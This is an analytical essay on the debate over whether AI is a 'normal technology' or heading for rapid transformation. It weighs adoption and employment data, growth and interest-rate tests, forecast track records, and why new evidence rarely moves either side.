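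Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey from about the same time. Most of the doctors surveyed used AI, but often for jobs like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The 76 and 12 per cent figures needn't contradict each other, because a doctor who once asked about a drug interaction might answer yes to one question and no to the other. Even so, the 76 per cent suggests that AI has already changed the profession, while the rise from 11 to 12 per cent suggests that it has barely done so.

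Newer data partly support each side. The St. Louis Fed compares actual use with predictions based on what AI can do in each job. The predicted rate for medical secretaries was 61 per cent, but only 16.8 per cent use AI. Use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for compliance, where privacy rules apply and errors have serious consequences. These are the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Yet 71 per cent of special education teachers use AI, about double the prediction. Workers who can decide how to do their jobs often find uses that nobody planned, much as Alexander says.

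He is right, then, that individuals can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, but that doesn't mean the institutions will change quickly. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still works in a hospital with the same number of beds, the same billing rules and the same liability for mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor used to attribute the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but now think there is a good reason for it. People who went online in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while computers became cheaper, connections became faster and websites multiplied. With AI, everyone gets each new capability at once and has to keep deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion slightly faster and made it feel dramatically faster. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the technology scholar Vinsel (2026)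 goes further and describes the pattern so far as "totally normal, and boring even", with a few enthusiasts showing what is possible and most others waiting until the use is obvious.

Experience with AI also seems to lead to more use. The St. Louis Fed finds that people who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, while age, education and sex explain little of the difference between workers. This supports the idea of a learning curve and suggests that the many recent adopters will use AI for more tasks as they gain experience, even if the models stop improving.

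### The missing jobs

If AI were replacing office workers, employment figures might show it before productivity figures did. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing at its 2005–19 rate. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

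The estimate measures a gap of about 4.5 per cent of the expected total but can't show what caused it. The researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing also points to other causes for at least the early part of the decline. April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, when very few companies could have reorganised around it, and the Federal Reserve had just spent a year raising interest rates exceptionally fast.

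Comparing workers who are affected differently by AI but similarly by the wider economy would give better evidence about cause. The Burning Glass report partly makes this comparison. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use a lot of AI, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. In August, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab estimated that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, according to Faisal (2026) in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*.

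An earlier Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), compared young workers in exposed jobs with other workers at the same companies, which is a stronger design because high interest rates or falling sales should affect the whole company. It still can't rule out every alternative, since companies that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 would cut back on them in particular, with or without AI. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that computer science graduates are among those having the hardest time, which fits both AI and overhiring as explanations.

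Layoff counts are less informative. Goldman Sachs economists found 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that weren't refilled. It also relies on companies' own explanations, and investing in AI sounds better to shareholders than having hired too many people. The monthly figures vary more than changes in the technology can explain. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May and for 1,265 in October, though the models were better in October.

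Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. The bank also finds that employment has grown more slowly where firms use more AI. This is a correlation between industries, and the losses are so far confined to a few, such as marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology sector. *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that output per worker is rising quickly in some AI-heavy industries while employment falls. Automation would produce this pattern, but output per worker also tends to rise when a company cuts its least productive staff for other reasons.

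The next recession should provide more evidence. Companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers replaced by automation, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If this holds for AI, a calm job market in 2026 may include jobs that companies already know they can do without. A recession may come soon, since American employment fell slightly in November. But it would also make AI's effect harder to separate from other causes of job losses.

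For now, AI's largest effect on the economy comes from building it. Goldman estimates that employment in construction exposed to data centres is 319,000 above trend. Annual American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion higher than in 2022, an increase equal to 2.1 per cent of GDP. This spending reflects what investors expect from AI, so it would be just as high now if AI later disappointed them.

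### How would economists recognise explosive growth?

An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in

ln 2 / ln 1.02 ≈ 35 years.

At 30 per cent a year, a rate economists often use to define explosive growth, an economy doubles in about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.30). It would double twice before a child born into it started school, while the slower-growing economy would take about a lifetime to do the same.

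William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, asked what an economy on its way to such growth would look like. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he divides what the economy uses into information, such as computing, and everything else. Computing keeps getting cheaper. The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how readily people replace other things with information as its price falls. Spending on information, relative to spending on everything else, changes in proportion to

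(relative price of information)^(1 − σ).

If σ is 2 and the price halves, relative spending doubles. Information becomes a growing share of the economy, and because it improves fastest, overall growth speeds up. If σ is 0.5, the same fall in price reduces relative spending by about 29 per cent. Computing becomes almost free but shrinks to a tiny share of the economy, which grows only as fast as the things computing can't replace. Amdahl's law describes the same effect inside a research laboratory.

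Nordhaus derived several tests from this. Productivity growth should accelerate, owners of capital should receive a rising share of national income because machines do more of the work, and information equipment should make up a rising share of all capital. Most of the tests failed when he checked them against American data. A few trends moved in the predicted direction, but so slowly that he put the crossing about a century away.

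Nordhaus's data predate ChatGPT, and at least one sign has since changed. Spending on AI hardware has grown by 2.1 per cent of GDP in four years while the cost of a given amount of computing has kept falling. This is consistent with an elasticity above 1, but also with an investment boom. To meet Nordhaus's test, the trend must last, and it must last because people keep finding uses for cheaper computing. Evidence of accelerating productivity, the most important sign, is much weaker. Even the generous reading of the survey data gives only an extra third of a percentage point a year, which is very far from 30 per cent.

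Interest rates allow a different kind of test, because they depend on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand more. The standard formula for the real interest rate, after inflation, is

*r* = ρ + θ*g*,

where ρ is how much people prefer the present to the future, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 per cent gives a rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. A mere 10 per cent chance of such growth would add about two and a half points to the rate over the years in question.

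Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023). They added that fear of extinction should also raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. So long-term rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they think it will go well or badly. Rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

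In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields moved noticeably, on average downward, and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

These results show that bond investors did not believe the rapid-transformation thesis, or had not thought about it. They are evidence about AI only to the extent that those investors understand it. The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. If people expect AI to enrich a few shareholders and threaten their own jobs, they may save more, which would push rates down. If rates rise from here, the cause could simply be companies borrowing heavily to build data centres.

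### Why slow diffusion says little about a later break

Alexander names the AI companies, the government and the military as the adopters that matter most to the scenario in *AI 2027*. The scenario doesn't predict that AI will transform hospitals and law firms before it automates AI research. Most other workplaces could look much as they do now until shortly before the break, which is partly why the two teams could agree on what early 2029 would probably be like.

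Suppose the diffusion seen so far had a probability of 0.95 under the normal-technology thesis and 0.8 under the rapid-transformation thesis. Someone who gave the two theses even odds should then lower their belief in rapid transformation to about 46 per cent. Much faster diffusion would have had a probability of 0.05 under the first thesis and 0.2 under the second, and seeing it would have raised that belief to 80 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but slow diffusion was likely under both theses, so observing it can't change anyone's belief much.

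The growth figures have the same weakness. Two economies could have identical national accounts from 2026 to the start of 2029, with both growing by 2 per cent a year. If one then grew by 30 per cent a year, it would have doubled from its 2026 size by the middle of 2031, while the other, still growing at 2 per cent, wouldn't double until 2061.

Some adoption data bear on the rapid-transformation thesis even before any break. AI companies have expert staff, few regulators and every reason to use their own products, so slow adoption there would have cast doubt on the research loop. AI has spread quickly in these companies, though people may disagree about how much it has sped up the work. Revenue also matters, because it helps to pay for chips. Worldwide spending on AI equipment and buildings will exceed $1 trillion in 2026, about ten times the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in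 July. Other companies earn money from AI too, but investors are paying for growth that hasn't happened yet. If customers' spending stopped growing, the money for chips would eventually run short, and slow diffusion would then delay the research loop.

The pace of diffusion would be much stronger evidence once an AI company had automated its research. If the company's models then improved far faster than before, but several years later most firms still used AI for only a twelfth of their work, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about the claim they care about most, that AI spreads through the economy slowly even when its capabilities improve quickly.

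## Why does new evidence so often fail to settle the argument?

Other observations besides slow adoption fit both theses. At the CSET workshop of July 2025, Toner and colleagues found that people with strong views about automated AI research mostly fell into two groups. One group expected rapid progress towards superintelligence. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in at least some important areas. Both groups' assumptions let them explain contrary evidence as a temporary departure from the course they had predicted. Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to use evidence to decide between the two views in advance.

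### Two results and two readings of each

One of their examples is that the leading models of 2025 were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, because the task seems so simple. Someone who expects fast progress can instead blame the software that connects the model to the computer, and predict that performance will jump once that software improves.

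Later events have only partly settled the question. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots now browse the web and buy things for their users, so the weakness was at least partly temporary. But the models and the tools improved over the same months, so it is hard to tell which had been the problem. In Google's November test of easy questions, most of the remaining errors came from visual perception, which agents need in order to click the right button.

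The other example is the rising share of research tasks that AI can do. People who expect fast progress see this as momentum, because each newly automated task speeds up work on automating the next. People who expect slow progress can reply that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress on those would only bring researchers to the next obstacle sooner.

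Data on the share of research tasks AI does can't distinguish between these readings until late in the process. Suppose AI does its share of the work ten times as fast as people, and that this share could either eventually reach 100 per cent or never pass 90. In both cases, as the share rises from 50 to 80 per cent, research speeds up from 1.8 to 3.6 times its original pace. An observer who sees the share reach 80 per cent therefore still can't tell whether it will stop at 90.

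### How two careful readers can move apart

Two hypothetical readers start at even odds between the theses and then learn of both results. The first blames the models' poor computer use on the models themselves and thinks AI has automated the easy tasks first. The second blames it on the tools and expects progress to continue. The table gives each reader's probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

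| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Poor computer use, if rapid transformation is coming | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Poor computer use, if AI is a normal technology | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rising share of automated tasks, if rapid transformation is coming | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rising share of automated tasks, if AI is a normal technology | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Belief in rapid transformation after the first result | 25% | 50% |
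| Belief in rapid transformation after both | 25% | 75% |

Each reader changes their estimate a lot after one result and not at all after the other. They end up 50 percentage points apart, though neither has ignored a fact or made an arithmetical mistake. Two more results of the same kinds, if independent of the first two, would take them to 10 and 90 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor describe something similar in the argument about how fast AI is spreading, where each side seems to become more certain of its interpretation as more data come out.

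A third reader, who can't tell whether the models or the tools cause the poor computer use, should average its two probabilities under rapid transformation. The average is 0.6, compared with 0.9 under normal technology, so this reader's belief in rapid transformation falls from 50 to 40 per cent. This reader would learn more from an experiment that gave the same model better tools than from another failed test.

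### A crux for one side only

In the summer of 2025, Scott Alexander wrote a long reply to the normal-technology essay for AI Futures Project, and Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September. The exchange is useful mainly because it showed that the two sides had different *cruxes*, or questions whose answers would change their view of the larger dispute.

Alexander argues against six of the essay's theses but calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". His team expected AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that the essay's judgements about what AI can't do would no longer matter. He was struck that the essay treated this as a side issue. "AI as Normal Technology" predicted that AI's role in AI research would grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees, since his team's model has no sudden jumps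 either, but he points out that continuous progress can still be very steep.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander had mostly talked past them. They had barely discussed recursive self-improvement because they argued that external limits would keep it from leading to superintelligence. They declined to answer him point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn, and offered moderated conversations as a better way to find out what each side meant.

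A hypothetical example shows the effect of a mismatched crux. Suppose two people both think there is an even chance that a company will achieve recursive self-improvement by 2030. The first gives rapid transformation a 90 per cent chance if that happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't, so 50 per cent overall. The second gives it 10 per cent and 2 per cent, so 6 per cent overall. If a company succeeded, the first person's estimate would rise from 50 to 90 per cent and the second's from 6 to 10.

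Someone who accepts both the external-limits argument and Narayanan and Kapoor's footnote conceding that self-improving AI would make them more likely to be wrong would hold roughly the second person's position. This helps explain why METR's report on Anthropic could be the most important news in years to Ajeya Cotra and leave someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument almost unmoved.

The two sides also draw different lessons from the same history. Developers spent two decades on self-driving cars, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the danger of testing on real roads. Alexander observes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He thinks the cars took so long mostly because the AI of that period needed so much data, and he sees no reason why later systems shouldn't need less.

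That is a good objection to the claim about learning, but it doesn't address approval. Licensing authorities can rely on a short test because they know from long experience how people who pass it drive afterwards. They would have no such record for a new kind of driver, however quickly it had learned.

### The same words for different things

Some of the argument is about claims nobody made. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objected that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI's social effects are unpredictable, and call the picture three to five years ahead "anyone's guess". They have since said that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, although it wouldn't have signalled that they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence view.

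Readers who misunderstand "normal" see evidence against the thesis in developments that don't conflict with what Narayanan and Kapoor meant. Those who think the word means predictable count every surprise, such as the mental harm that some chatbots have done, and those who think it means unimpressive count every difficult proof that AI produces.

People can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether AGI exists, because they define it differently. Narayanan can call today's models AGI in the economic sense, while someone who means strong AGI says it hasn't arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will necessarily be able to tell, even in hindsight, whether someone has built AGI.

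The dispute over "superintelligence" is partly about whether the word means anything. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can rank different species on a single scale of intelligence. Alexander answers with a half-serious 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which used the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is certainly larger than a person, even if it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is. Alexander accepts that comparisons between similar minds often have no good answer, but thinks that a big enough gap would make such questions unimportant.

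His reply rebuts the charge that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a system so much more capable than people. A sceptic could accept the whole analogy and still expect AI to stay close to the human level in the tasks that matter.

### Dates and advice

When the *AI 2027* team ask what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will be much like 2025. The team then ask about 2035 or 2045, and see the lack of a detailed answer as a flaw in the normal-technology framework. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios are meaningful only within the other side's worldview. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but couldn't have predicted electricity or computers.

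Alexander had tried and failed to get a probability and a date from Narayanan and Kapoor, so he guessed from the comparison with industrialisation and electrification, which were roughly 50 to 100 years apart. He wasn't sure whether they would accept 25 years, or 200.

"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't date the changes it expects. That is reasonable, since nobody can date a change that depends on inventions nobody has thought of yet, but it makes the thesis harder to test. To weigh an observation made in 2030, a reader needs to know how probable it was under both theses, and will have to guess one of the two probabilities.

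The normal-technology thesis is also partly advice, and evidence about AI's abilities can't refute advice. If governments ignored Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations and AI transformed the world within a few years, the forecast would have been wrong, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that the advice was good.

Two of the six theses that Alexander attacks are about which dangers deserve preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that the true risk is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the matter. They also count catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended, as speculative. They exclude nuclear war because they think its probability mostly reflects chance.

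Alexander doubts that the two kinds of risk are so different. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, so the chance of nuclear war isn't really known either. He also argues that someone who is very unsure about a danger shouldn't act as if it certainly doesn't exist. The two sides could agree on every fact about today's models and still disagree about how to act under uncertainty.

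### Do people at least agree about the present?

If the two sides disagreed only because they had different beliefs about today's AI, better measurement would bring them together. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from surveys Anthropic carried out in August. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees, and reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but their expectations were very different.

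| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Say that AI cuts a task it suits to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

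So the groups agreed on what AI can do now but still disagreed about the future. The last row shows that they also differed widely on how much time AI currently saves. Both groups may be right about their own work, since Anthropic's employees have early access to strong models, know them well and do a lot of programming.

The economists put each person's answers into a model of the American economy. The median result for growth in 2030 was 5.4 per cent for the public and 17.1 per cent for Anthropic's staff, and beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap. If those rates lasted, the economy would double in about 13 years at the public's rate and in less than four and a half at the staff's. Respondents might not have endorsed these figures, since the model produced them. But even the public's figure is well over twice the usual growth rate, so the average American in the survey does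 not represent people who expect slow change.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was nearly the same. The researchers infer that the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the labour market. Experience may not be the whole explanation, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join Anthropic, and its employees have a financial interest in being right.

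Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the *AI 2027* team in their theory of how AI's abilities change society, as well as in the abilities they expect. The survey suggests that if the American public expected the same abilities as Anthropic's staff, it would draw similar conclusions about unemployment. But Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that forecast of abilities and still predict decades of gradual change.

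### Twenty-two people who tried to persuade each other

A 2023 experiment tested whether long discussion could bring people closer to agreement on a related question, the danger AI poses to humanity. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, or to design a study that could show who is right. It followed a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in summer 2022, in which specialists and generalist forecasters differed widely about the main risks to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Four months of discussion during the tournament, with rewards for sharing good arguments, hardly changed either side's views.

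The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the follow-up, held in April and May 2023. The institute chose 22 people from both backgrounds who disagreed about AI, and they spent many hours reading about the subject and discussing it. The worried group gave a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12 per cent. Again, neither group moved far towards the other.

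If the two sides had disagreed mainly because they didn't know each other's arguments, all this discussion should have removed much of the disagreement. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, presents it as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

When starting odds are this far apart, even people who weigh evidence identically also find it hard to agree. Suppose both groups saw evidence that was 12 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe was coming as it would be otherwise. The worried group should raise its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 75 per cent, and the sceptics should raise theirs from 0.12 to about 1.4 per cent. Both would have responded correctly, yet the gap between them would grow from 20 percentage points to more than 70. After three independent observations of this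 strength, the sceptics should be at about 67 per cent.

Some of the disagreement was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years. Someone who expects the danger in 2300 and someone who expects it in 2040 may largely agree about what AI could eventually do, but they will interpret today's news very differently.

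Later results showed that both sides of the 2022 tournament had underestimated how capable AI would become. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent chance to benchmark results that AI then achieved. That error should have made them less confident in their short-term AI forecasts, but it has much less bearing on the risk of catastrophe, because a model can do very well on a benchmark without being dangerous.

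For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. The scholars rarely gave up their theories, but they often came to understand better when each theory held. One participant thought that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". One group did change its mind, after discovering that its own choice of analysis was partly responsible for a result that contradicted the existing model.

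These scholars could run an experiment together and see the result within a few years at most, an advantage that people arguing about AI lack. Everyone who answered had finished the project or nearly finished it, so the answers leave out people who quit in frustration and might have given a gloomier account.

### Is it irrational not to budge?

There are some signs of bias. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* attributes the essay's lasting popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and its author admits to wanting this too. Employees of AI companies have an obvious reason to hope it is wrong. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Careful weighing of the evidence could still lead to extreme views about the distant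 future, but the pattern also fits people who look for confirmation where nobody can soon prove them wrong.

Motives don't show that a belief is false, however, and there is a good case for changing one's mind slowly. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen divided people reacting to the new coronavirus into "growthers" and "base-raters". Growthers extrapolated the infection curve and expected a global pandemic. Base-raters thought that the world is hard to model, trends seldom last, and most things don't change very quickly. Cowen noted that Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting often favours the base-raters' way of thinking.

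Alexander uses the episode against Narayanan and Kapoor, since the growthers were right. He also raises the objection that he may have picked a convenient example, and mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, when the base-raters were right. Someone who abandoned their framework at every alarm of the past century would have been wrong far more often than someone who kept it.

Whether it is reasonable to keep a view depends on how much evidence has accumulated against it. Suppose a person gives rapid transformation a 5 per cent chance because earlier technologies took decades to change the economy. A surprising result that is three times as likely under rapid transformation as under normal technology should raise that figure to about 14 per cent. The person would still be right to think that AI is probably a normal technology. Three more independent results of the same strength should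 raise the figure to 32 per cent, then 59, then 81, and it would be unreasonable to remain at 5 per cent after all four.

That mistake is easy to miss because each result can seem too weak to matter when it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale", and the same is probably true of their opponents. This is a reason for anyone who relies on either worldview to plan for the other, even in years when all the news seems to fit their own.

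## Which evidence has changed minds, and which tests could change more?

Several prominent people in the debate have changed their forecasts since April 2025 and explained why. Nearly all of these changes concern how soon AI companies will automate their own research. The evidence has had much less effect on views of how society will respond.

### Dates that moved both ways

The *AI 2027* team has changed its dates most often. By November 2025, its three forecasters had moved their medians for strong AGI two to four years later, which they attributed in *Asterisk* to events since publication and improvements in their forecasting model. The dates then moved earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August the team's dates barely changed, and Kokotajlo,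 the most bullish member, gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would arrive before 2029. Three months later, everyone on the team thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. But in February, when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their numerical predictions for 2025, they found the world moving at only about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75. At 65 per cent, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The world was therefore behind the scenario on most measures but ahead on the speed-up in AI progress, which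 drives the scenario's events.

The new dates depend heavily on that one measure. When the team kept only the runs of its model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median date for replacing the research staff was February 2027. The date moved later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The team doesn't yet know why its earlier model was so far off. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true overall speed-up were only 1.3-fold, which would remove much of the reason for the change.

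A year earlier, evidence had moved some people the other way. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonably compelling arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant AI that could finish eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August. Instead, METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. That was about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jumps he had thought possible. Other people adopted the normal-technology thesis in response to GPT-5, though Narayanan and Kapoor warned that they might have misunderstood it.

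Dwarkesh Patel's views changed more. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought it plausible in 2027. He says progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem. He also cites METR's assessment and the AI companies' own data.

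Two years earlier, Patel had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why language models that knew so many fields didn't connect them to make discoveries. In July 2026 Narayanan cited a remark by Patel to illustrate how far AI lagged behind people in creativity. By November Patel thought AI was making such connections in mathematics all the time.

Narayanan has changed his mind less. He and Kapoor gave recursive self-improvement little space in their 2025 essay. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that people should take it seriously because serious companies are racing towards it, but that he wasn't "particularly losing sleep over it". He thinks self-improvement could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, since a computer can check such gains, but he doubts it will bring similar gains in creativity.

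Neither Patel nor Narayanan switched from one thesis to the other. Patel already expected superintelligence within about a decade, and Narayanan still expects adaptation to take decades regardless of progress in the lab.

### How have the forecasts scored?

In October, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

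| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
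| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Nothing large yet (most forecasters) | Nothing large yet |

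Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether this would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a forecast that keeps adding two points a year will soon be far too low.

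The misses in the first three rows aren't independent, because they could all come from underestimating the same trend. They are still a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of capabilities, especially in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median expert forecast of 60 per cent that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd himself had given a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, but AI solved one in September 2026.

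The same panel has changed its views only modestly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. Participants forecast AI's level in 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological impact devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who had also answered this question nine months earlier, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

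The experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would match electricity by 2040 (level 8) and the same chance that it would surpass electricity (levels 9 and 10). Even a match by 2040 could be sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, since they think AI's full effects will take decades.

The panel also estimated when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming the panel reaches that agreement before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. This definition sets a lower standard than strong AGI, yet the dates are about twenty years later than the *AI 2027* team's.

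When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time took a person an hour and a half. The three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between three and three and a half hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a new Anthropic model that reached three hours and six minutes. The panel answered before the Millennium Prize result and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its next AGI forecasts should show how much these results matter to people who hadn't already expected rapid change.

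### Right about AI, wrong about society

A forecaster can be right about AI technology and wrong about its social effects, so the two need separate scores. Narayanan and Kapoor rate Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", highly on technology and poorly on social effects. Most of the forecasters in Todd's review had the opposite record, because they greatly underestimated how fast capabilities would improve but were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on output or jobs.

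They deserve only a little credit for this. In most 18-month periods no technology changes national output noticeably, so someone who always predicts no effect will nearly always be right but will miss the rare cases that matter most. The *AI 2027* team also expected few effects this early. AI progressed more slowly than the team forecast, but revenue, which partly measures what society does with AI, was higher than it forecast.

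A good record of predicting AI capabilities is therefore a reason to trust someone's predictions about what AI will do in the laboratory, but only weak evidence that they are right about how hospitals or governments will behave. Similarly, a test that measures only what AI can do will mostly change people's views about capabilities, which earlier evidence has already changed.

### From joint metrics to separate ones

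In their joint statement, the two groups wrote that metrics for telling their predicted futures apart in advance could be an important contribution, and that they were still working on some together. A reader asked in response what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view.

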